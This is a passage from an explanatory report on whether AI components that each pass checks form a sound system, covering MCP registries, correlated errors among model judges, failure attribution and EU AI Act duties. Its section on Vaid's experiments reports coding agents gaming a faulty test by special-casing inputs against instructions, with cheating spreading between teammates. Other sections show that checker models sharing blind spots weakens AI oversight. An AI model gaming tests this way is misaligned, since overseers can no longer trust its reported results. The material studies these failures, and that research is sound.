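An entry that failed was not necessarily abandoned. The second study excluded projects with no open issues, which would include a small server whose sole maintainer had resolved every issue. Guo and colleagues report more directly that 22% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year. That figure is doubtful because MCP was less than a year old when the study appeared in September 2025. Some of these servers may be older projects that the marketplaces listed by mistake. Popularity doesn't help much in finding good servers. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a dataset of about 14,000 servers and clients, most of which had fewer than ten stars, the bookmarks that users leave on the code-sharing site GitHub. Kraishan found that stars were only a weak sign of better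 security.

In Kraishan's census, 4,453 servers had no usable link to a GitHub repository and another 2,548 had dead links. Together these are about a third of the registry. Some may be well-run commercial services with private code, but an outside investigator starting from the registry would have no code to read.

The registry also keeps no record of what each server's tools do. None of its 72,606 version records included tool definitions, so Kraishan could compare only descriptions, packages and network addresses. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 41% had kept the same names while a description or destination changed. Many of these changes may have been harmless improvements in wording, but 370 servers had moved their address to a different host.

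MCP lets a server notify connected software that its tools have changed, so an agent can get the current list. But nobody can use the registry in November to look up what a tool did in June. Because the model reads the tool descriptions, a new description could also change how the shop's agent behaves, even if nobody at the shop has changed the agent.

Tool servers can also have broad permissions even when their task is narrow. Kraishan notes that a server's code runs with the user's credentials and access to the user's files. A server that only converts currencies may therefore be able to read files unrelated to its task. Instagram could make the software that launched its models update the company's registry, but the operator of a public registry has much less control over strangers. A company can keep its own list of approved servers and record the tool definitions itself.

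Agents are harder to count than tool servers, because a lead agent may create them to answer a single question and no public registry lists them. Surveys cited in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* found that more than half of large IT companies were using agents by 2025, but that figure does not show how many agents each company had or who was responsible for them.

The number of connections matters too. In 2025, 81% of the 341 client programs that Guo and colleagues examined could connect to only one tool server, so they had nothing like Uber's web of dependencies. Claude Science, released in 2026, came with more than 60 skills and connectors.

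## Do AI components that pass their own checks make a sound whole?

Anthropic could test each of the 60 or so skills and connectors in Claude Science separately. But 60 parts form 1,770 pairs and many more combinations of three or more, so nobody is likely to test every combination. Drexler's case for AI services therefore depends on the premises that parts which pass their tests combine into a sound whole and that independent parts can catch each other's mistakes. Researchers have found exceptions to both premises, but also one striking success.

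### Two fair advertisers

In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) asked whether a system is fair if every part is fair. By their main definition, a procedure is fair if it treats similar people similarly. Each task has its own measure of how far apart two people are, with a distance of 0 for people alike in every way relevant to the task. Two people's chances of a favourable decision may differ by no more than the distance between them.

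Suppose an employer and a kettle shop both want the only advertising space on a web page. Ann and Beth are equally qualified for the employer's job, so the employer bids for each of them with 50% probability. Ann has just moved house, so the shop bids for her with 80% probability and for Beth with 20%. The shop's bidding is also fair, as long as the distance between them as kettle buyers is at least 0.6. If both advertisers bid, the shop wins because it pays more.

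Ann sees the job advertisement only if the employer bids and the shop does not, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. For Beth, the probability is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Beth is four times as likely to see a job that suits them both equally, even though an audit of either advertiser alone would find nothing wrong.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that such cases exist for any two tasks on which people can differ, whatever rule settles ties. Some combinations are still fair. Ann and Beth would have had the same chance of seeing the job if the shop had bid equally often for both.

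One repair, which leaves both advertisers' procedures unchanged, is for the page to pick an advertiser at random and let only that one decide whether to bid. With equal odds, Ann and Beth each see the job advertisement 25% of the time. But Ann now sees some advertisement 65% of the time instead of 90%, so the page sells less space. Only whoever runs the page can make this repair, because neither advertiser controls how the two bids combine. Dwork and Ilvento also show that parts which seem unfair can make a fair system, so tests of the parts aren't enough to show that a system is unfair either.

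### What engineers knew before language models spread

Engineers met related problems in older machine-learning systems. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a program that captioned photographs in three steps. A detector listed words for what was in the picture. A simple language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a third component chose the caption that fitted the picture best. The researchers paid people online to correct each component's output, ran the rest of the program on the corrected version, and had people judge the captions.

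People found 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory. Correcting the detector's list of objects raised this to 69.1%, but correcting its list of activities lowered it to 57.1%. Correcting both lists gave 68.0%, slightly less than correcting the objects alone. These small drops could be due to chance, since there were only 1,000 photographs, but a correction did make the caption worse for one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector had wrongly listed a computer. After people removed it from the list, the language model, which rated a bear in glasses as improbable, produced a caption about a person. The captions improved most when people corrected all three components together, which raised the satisfactory share to 86.9%.

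A year earlier, Google engineers had warned of a similar effect in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). They describe "correction cascades", in which developers train one model to adjust the output of another. A system built this way can reach a point where improving any one part makes the whole worse. Suppose the kettle shop has one model that forecasts sales in London and another that adjusts that forecast for Leeds. The London model always predicts too much, so the Leeds model has learned to subtract a little extra. If the London team fixes its model, the Leeds model will still subtract the extra, and the Leeds shop will run out of kettles.

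The London team may not know the Leeds model exists. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for programs that read a model's output without its owners' knowledge. They sum up the general difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

These two works describe models that developers trained for one job and then adjusted to each other. A general model can now caption a photograph by itself, which removes the boundary where the teddy bear got lost. Newer research mostly combines general models, and it finds a different main problem, which Sculley and colleagues mentioned only briefly. A group of models works well when its members make different mistakes, so improving one model can make the group less accurate if its remaining mistakes overlap more with the others'.

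### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Components built on the same base model share its blind spots, and no trace would show this connection. Different models trained on much the same text may share blind spots too.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that covers the other cases:

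P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and, for checkers with equal miss rates, 1 if they always miss the same faults. When both miss 10%, the second term is ρ × 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 adds 4.5 percentage points to the 1% of faults that both would miss if their misses were independent, so 5.5% get past both checkers. The second checker then catches 45% of the faults the first one misses, instead of 90%.

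Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, while choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

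This can distort how AI systems judge each other. When Goel and colleagues used a large Qwen model to mark answers, it passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right to the small Qwen model's 41%.

Four papers measured the correlation directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 15 models a mixture of test questions and then a harder set. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models' rough estimates of quantities.

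| Work | What the models did | Average correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Judged whether claims were true | 0.25 |
| Kohli | Judged whether one sentence followed from another | 0.39 |
| Chen | Answered test questions | 0.46 (mixed set), 0.38 (harder set) |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Estimated quantities | 0.59 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecast events | 0.77 |

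The last two rows are not strictly comparable with the others because they measure how far off each answer was, not just whether it was wrong. Forecasters also err together when something happens that nobody expected. Even so, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters' errors was typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

Some pairs of models may be nearly independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, versions of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. A developer who wants a Gemini model to check a Claude model therefore has to measure the two models' shared errors on the job the models will do.

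Correlation also limits how much a developer can gain by adding checkers. Kohli uses a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth, where ρ is their average correlation:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.39). The panel was right on 72% of items, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. The panel's best member alone was right on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge was right on 84% and the panel on 78%, so adding the other eight judges lowered accuracy.

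Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 human readers chose it, and deliberately included many sentences on which the readers disagreed. But even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Buying the second checker from a different company may help little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs from 15 models, using two methods of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, mixed-family pairs had a lower correlation than same-family pairs (0.26 against 0.36), but both models in a mixed-family pair still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With the other method, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse. In the formula, shared error depends on the miss rates as well as the correlation, so a checker that errs differently but more often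 may be no improvement.

The correlation between pairs of checkers can also hide how often the whole group fails. Suppose three checkers look at four faults. In the first case, all three miss the first fault, and each also misses a different one of the remaining faults. In the second case, all three catch the first fault, and a different pair misses each of the others. Every checker misses two faults and every pair jointly misses one in both cases, so the correlations are identical, but a fault gets past all three checkers only in the first case.

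Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as predicted by a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations. No vote or router can choose a correct answer that none of the models gave. The exact rate is uncertain because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would count against every model.

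An overseer can detect some of the errors that models share without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the method could show without an answer key that at least 11% were. It can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because this looks the same as two models agreeing on the truth.

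### Messages that nobody rejects

Components can also misinterpret each other's messages in ways that no interface check would catch. In typed software, programmers declare what kind of value each message must contain, such as a date or a whole number. If the order program sends "about two kilos" where the delivery service expects a whole number of grams, the delivery service rejects the message and somebody notices the error. A language model given the same words will probably work out a number and continue.

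This tolerance is often useful. An AI delivery agent might handle an Irish postcode that nobody planned for, whereas an ordinary program would reject it. But a rejected message is also a warning. Most of the interaction failures that Tang and colleagues found in ordinary software caused crashes or stopped jobs, which people notice. A component that can interpret almost any message will rarely stop, so people get fewer of these warnings.

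Type checks have never caught every mismatch between services. The delivery service, which used grams, and the stock service, which used kilograms, could both have declared that they send numbers. Sculley and colleagues described the same problem in machine-learning systems, where one plain number might be a multiplier and another a decision threshold. They recommended attaching information to each prediction about what it means and how other programs should use it.

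Ordinary words leave much more room for this kind of mistake. Suppose a refund agent checks a receipt and writes "refund approved". Its developers mean that the receipt is genuine, but the payment agent's developers expect "approved" to mean that a manager has authorised the payment, so the payment agent pays. A typed interface could have separate fields for the receipt check and the manager's authorisation, and the payment agent could refuse to pay while the second was empty. But the developers would first have to notice that these were two different facts.

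*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that strict format checks help. In the study, agents moved disks between pegs in a puzzle and had to report each move in a fixed format. The researchers first used a program that repaired badly formatted answers, then a stricter one that discarded them. Badly formatted answers often came with confused reasoning, and discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong.

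The stricter program checked only the format. At step 10,241, some agents proposed a move that would put disk 13 on disk 2, although the rules forbid putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They had taken the wrong end of a list as the top of the pile. The program accepted their answers because they had the right kinds of numbers in the right places. A few lines of code that checked each move against the puzzle's rules would have rejected them. Developers can write such code to check disk moves or refund limits, but not to check whether one agent has understood another's summary of a complaint.

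### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave teams of coding agents programming problems in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that checked for that test's input and returned the wrong answer.

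Vaid ran 17 experiments and recorded the design and predictions before each one. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for each round it worked. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna and come from several experiments with slightly different conditions, so small differences between rows mean little.

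| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| The record adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An honest agent warns the team about an unlabelled cheat | 20% |
| An honest agent warns the team about an accepted cheat | 82% |

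A developer who tested these agents one at a time would have expected about one in fourteen to cheat. The reviewer is an even clearer example of a component that passed its own check. It approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could still see how to pass the test. Removing it might help, but Vaid did not test this.

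Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably contributed. One is that the agents treated "accepted" as permission to cheat, although it meant only that the code had passed the tests. Among agents that had no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included a sentence stating that passing code is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out. The other explanation is that a teammate's cheat gave agents a method that worked, which would explain why most agents copied cheats even when the automatic label was "rejected".

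The effect persisted within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. This modestly supports Drexler's suggestion that developers erase AI systems' memories between problems.

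Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when planted honest agents kept silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail, so copying was not the only cause. The spread was not inevitable, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the same networks.

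Cheating rates varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time with no cheat in the record and 86% with one, while GPT-5.6 Terra went from 17% to 58%. A developer who compared the last two models with no cheat in the record would have chosen GPT-4.1, even though it cheated much more often than GPT-5.6 Terra once a teammate had cheated. The rankings may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

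The team of agents exposed a weakness that was nearly invisible in single agents. The failure did not come purely from their interaction, because one test was faulty and the agents that cheated broke an explicit rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. It is still unknown how often a first cheat appears in ordinary use and whether other kinds of rule-breaking spread as easily.

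### A million steps without an error

The best evidence that many small AI components can make a reliable whole is the puzzle experiment by Meyerson and colleagues. Errors normally accumulate when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with a probability of 99.9% and the steps fail independently, the chance that two steps both succeed is 0.999², and the chance that 1,000 all succeed is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

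An agent that gets each step right 999 times in 1,000 has a 37% chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an error. Over a million steps, its chance is practically zero.

The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests that Meyerson and colleagues cite, leading 2025 models failed beyond five or six disks when they had to list every move.

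Meyerson and colleagues had each agent make a single move. The agent received the rules, a standard strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. Several agents answered each step separately, and the system kept collecting answers until one led every other by three votes.

The effect of this rule follows from a short argument. Take the worst case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. Let *p* be the chance that a vote is right, and *k* the lead an answer needs to win. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image, in which every right vote becomes a wrong one and the wrong answer wins. The original sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, and its mirror image has *k* more wrong ones. The original is therefore (p/(1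 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The same ratio applies to every such pair of sequences, so it also gives the overall odds that the right answer wins:

P(right answer wins) = pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.999 and a required lead of three, the odds are 999³ to 1, or about a billion to one.

| Lead needed | Chance of error at each step | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps | Chance of finishing 1,048,575 steps |
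|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 99.9% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

The system completed the puzzle without error. It made more than three million calls to the model, but the number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, because the required lead rises with the logarithm of the number of steps.

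Splitting the task into single moves made the voting practical. If each agent produced 5,000 moves at once, with 99.9% accuracy per move, only 0.7% of the answers would be entirely correct, and the system would have to collect a huge number of answers before any one pulled ahead. With one move per agent, most votes agree immediately.

The method requires the steps to be known in advance. The prompts contained a strategy that determines every move, so the agents only had to follow it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could do the same, and they chose the puzzle to study how reliably models carry out a plan. They also tried a more general version on multiplication, where the right answer is beyond dispute. In this version, agents proposed ways to divide each problem and voted on the proposals. It solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and reached 95%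 on six-digit ones.

The answers must also be easy to compare and check. Two correct moves in the puzzle are identical, so a program can count the votes. But good replies to a complaint about a kettle will differ in wording, so another model would have to decide whether they mean the same thing, which adds a source of error. The researchers also knew the right move for every position, so they could measure the model's error rate before the full run and calculate how large a lead in votes they needed.

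Finally, the voters' errors must be sufficiently independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. The puzzle's voters were all copies of one model, yet their errors were more independent than those of the nine judges from seven families, who were worth about two votes. The copies made random slips, while the judges shared misconceptions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* measured both kinds of error. When several copies of a model estimated the same quantity, their answers scattered almost independently around that model's typical answer. But the typical answers of different models tended to be wrong on the same questions, so thirty answers from different models were worth only about 1.65 independent ones.

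Voting corrects scattered errors but reinforces an error that most voters share. If each voter had only a 40% chance of getting a step right, and the rest chose the same wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead would cut the chance of a correct result from 40% to 23%. The closest case was the mix-up about the top of the pile at step 10,241, where the right answer won only after 18 votes. If a wrong answer had won at any of the million steps, the solution would have been spoiled.

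Meyerson and colleagues compare their agents to microservices, which developers can also update, test and monitor separately. They suggest that small steps would make AI easier to audit and control. But their system had few of the features that caused trouble at Uber. It was more like one program calling the same function a million times than like thousands of services with different owners. One team built it, every agent used the same prompt template, and each step depended only on the one before.

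Its voters also worked in isolation. None saw how the others had answered the same step, so a bad answer could not spread between them as the cheats did in Vaid's teams. Isolation is a drawback on harder problems, where agents may need each other's discoveries. OpenAI passed findings between its Navier–Stokes agents, which could have spread a mistake as easily as a good idea, though the Lean checker would have rejected a false proof.

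## Can a failure in an AI pipeline be traced to someone responsible?

Suppose the kettle shop starts selling a voice-controlled kettle. One company supplies the speech software, a second supplies the agent that decides what the kettle should do, and a third supplies the base model the agent runs on. A customer says "heat it to eighty". The speech software transcribes this as "heat it for eighty", the agent tells the kettle to boil for eighty minutes, and the kettle boils dry and damages the kitchen.

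An investigator could ask which step went wrong, which organisation controlled it, or who is accountable for the damage, and the answers may differ. The speech software made the earliest mistake, but the shop may have switched off a message asking the customer to confirm, and a court might make the shop pay whether or not it did.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Researchers call the search for the faulty step failure attribution. Much of their work uses Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs from systems of several AI agents. For each run, people labelled the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. If the run has steps 1 to *T*, the decisive step is

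t* = min { t : correcting step t turns failure into success }

and the responsible agent is the one that took that step. In the kettle example, *t** is the speech software's mistake.

The 2025 experiments gave language models the record of each run and asked them to name the agent and the step responsible for the failure. The models either read the whole record at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time. Step accuracy was much lower, at 25.5% on one part of the collection and 8.8% on the other, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026).

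MAST, a taxonomy from the same year, classifies failures instead of locating them. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. Three people who independently labelled 15 runs agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

People can agree about what they see in a run without knowing what made it fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the MAST researchers found checking failures in many successful runs too. If an agent skips a check in 60% of failed runs and 55% of successful ones, the missing check is a poor explanation for any particular failure.

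Newer methods follow information through the run. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draw a graph of which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. A web-browsing agent found a correct table at step 12. At step 16 another agent left *Demon Slayer* out of one list, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The graph linked the three steps. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the human labellers had, because the table was correct but the comparison was wrong.

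Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, instead trained a small model for the job, together with the software that runs it. The table gives the best results from both works.

| Collection | How the failures arose | Right agent | Right step | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Agents failed by themselves and people labelled the runs | 72.3% | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
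| Who&When Pro (300 text runs) | Researchers put an error into a successful run | 85.4% | 80.3% | Deng and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | People labelled failed runs with fuller records | 70.8% | 38.4% | Su and colleagues |

The two TraceElephant scores come from different versions of the small model, so no single system achieved both. Neither study tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may do better.

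The higher scores on Who&When Pro are probably due in part to how its makers built it. They inserted a controlled error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). Every run therefore has a definite cause of failure, but an inserted error may also be easier to spot than one an agent makes in ordinary work.

A tool that identifies the right agent 72% of the time is useful to an engineer, because checking a wrong suggestion takes only a few minutes. But a company that used it to decide which supplier should pay for a kitchen would blame the wrong one in more than a quarter of cases like those in Who&When.

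### Why a complete record may not identify the cause

More detailed records help, and the TraceElephant paper reports large gains from showing models the agents' inputs as well as their outputs. But even experts with a complete record often disagree about where a run went wrong. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three people with professional experience of AI systems labeled every step of 289 runs. In up to about 60% of cases, they disagreed about which step caused the failure. For example, one expert thought the agents should have searched the web before writing any code, while another thought it was fine to start with code.

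Three experts could disagree about the kettle in the same way. One might blame the speech software for the wrong word, another the agent for not asking what "eighty" meant, and the third the kettle for accepting an instruction to boil for eighty minutes. Correcting any one of these errors would have saved the kitchen. Blaming the earliest error is a convention, and it favours whoever comes last in the chain.

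Language models are better at attributing failures than early results suggested, according to In and colleagues. When they asked models several times and compared the answers with all the experts' views, the models found many of the same faults and gave similar reasons. This is a good way to list things to repair, but it is less useful for assigning blame. If the list includes every supplier, the shop still doesn't know which one is responsible.

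Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that served simulated airline and shop customers, where success depended on the final state of a database. For each failed run, they looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found one in 66 of 596 failures (11%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a person while the task was still possible.

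By convention, the label for such a run goes on the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was therefore right for 67% to 96% of the runs in their data. Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how far a method beats the best simple rule of this kind:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule based only on position

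If a method scores 80% where always naming the last step scores 75%, reading the run has added five percentage points. On failures where the agent gave up, the methods the researchers tested did no better than the last-step rule, although several published systems still clearly beat it on other collections of failures. On failures with a decisive step that the researchers could confirm, the rule scored close to chance.

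A judge would have less trouble with these cases, because people can be liable for failing to act. If an agent receives a customer's report of a burning smell and does nothing, nobody needs to find the exact step where it should have replied.

Even where a run contains an obvious mistake, the record shows only what happened and not what would have happened otherwise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an earlier event should restore the system to that point, change only that event and let the system continue. Language models make different choices on different attempts, so the investigator may have to do this many times and compare

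P(failure with the original event) − P(failure with the event corrected)

If the kettle boils dry in 80 of 100 attempts with the wrong word and in 10 of 100 with the right one, the wrong word raised the risk by 70 percentage points. If the figures are instead 80 and 75, the main cause is something else, though the record of the original accident would look the same in either case.

Restoring the system is also harder than it seems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test program whose tools failed at random, then restarted it from each one. The restored copies agreed with each other every time, which would have satisfied most testers. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved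 that too, all 24 matched the original.

That experiment involved no language model, and its final results were the same with or without the flaw, but it still suggests caution about replayed evidence. Several existing methods rerun parts of a failed run, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurements of how faithfully any of them restored the original conditions. An exact replay may be impossible if the model runs on a supplier's computers. The shop might be able to test the agent company's current version but not the one that was running on the day of the fire.

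An agent's share of the blame can also depend on the work it starts from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of a series of bugs when each repair started from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on the code left by earlier repairs. In another experiment they cite, models were far more likely to correct a false claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when the same words appeared as their own reasoning. A developer who inserts one agent's conclusions into another's private reasoning may therefore share responsibility for a mistake that the second agent fails to correct.

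### Which organisation controlled the step

Once an investigator has found a faulty step, they may need to question more than the component's supplier, because several organisations may have shaped what the component did. The base model's developer trained it, the agent company wrote its standing instructions, and the shop decided what it could make the kettle do. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in such instructions, notes that each organisation in the chain can add instructions and usually sees only the ones it added. The shop's instruction "never bother the customer with questions" might conflict with the agent company's "ask if a quantity is unclear", and neither company would know.

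For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects about guidelines for responsible AI. The engineers often felt that the questions in these guidelines were outside their responsibility, or that they had no power to address them. Those who made general components could say that harm depended on how customers used them, while those who built products from components could say that they hadn't collected the training data.

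Since Parnas, software engineers have had good reasons to ignore how other people's components work. Widder (2023) argues that this habit leads people to disown ethical questions about the components they build on and about how their own work is later used. The study's 27 interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but they do show how the problem of many hands can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. The speech company's engineers may have measured their error rate carefully without considering that somebody would connect the software to a heating element.

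Contracts between companies make it harder to look further. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how much of the chain any one participant can see. The shop knows the agent company, because it pays it. It may not know which base model the agent uses, or that the agent company changed models last month. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, lists four features that Cobbe and colleagues find in these chains:

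- Several organisations that depend on each other share the production and use of a system.
- The organisations and the flows of data between them keep changing.
- The largest providers operate in many markets and at several stages of the chain.
- The chains increasingly depend on a few providers.

The first two obstacles resemble problems from the history of microservices, including the changing connections at Meta and Uber. The last two are different. Even after a small company has traced a fault to a very large model provider, it may have little power to make the provider explain or repair anything, and it may have no other provider to turn to.

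Public information about agents would help to fill the gaps, but little is available. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most developers share little about safety, testing or effects on society. Kraishan's census of the MCP registry showed that the tools agents use are often poorly documented too. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of who needs what from AI supply chains, describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, where poor records let each participant plausibly blame another.

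*No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine categories of conditions under which, it argues, nobody can be held accountable for an AI system. They include responsibility spread across a supply chain and the inability to trace an effect to its cause. These are serious obstacles to finding out what happened, but a legislature can still decide in advance who will be held accountable, even if the cause remains unknown.

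### Who has to answer under the law

The EU AI Act of 2024 assigns duties mainly according to an organisation's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, build in automatic logging and make sure people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

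An organisation's role can change depending on what it does with an AI system. Suppose the kettle shop buys a system that summarises complaints and starts using it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the shop becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose. It would also become the provider if it put its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modified one. The original provider then has to cooperate and hand over necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

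Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a tool or component for it to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. This duty doesn't cover suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. Separately, the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them, with an exception for some open-source models.

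The Act thus makes one company responsible for a whole high-risk system and entitles it to some of the information it needs. QSSI had a similar role in the rescue of HealthCare.gov. But a voice-controlled kettle and an agent that answers complaints are probably not high-risk, so most of these duties would not apply to the kettle shop's ordinary products.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. An amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 delays them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The package mainly changes timing and paperwork, and it keeps the basic division between providers and deployers.

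*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may be unable to manage the risks the law assigns to it. A supplier may keep a known risk confidential or not know it has created one, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact. The paper proposes keeping the regulated user primarily responsible but giving suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. In the kettle example, the agent company would bear more responsibility if it had known that its agent guessed at missing units. This is fairer than blaming the shop for everything, but it again requires establishing who did what.

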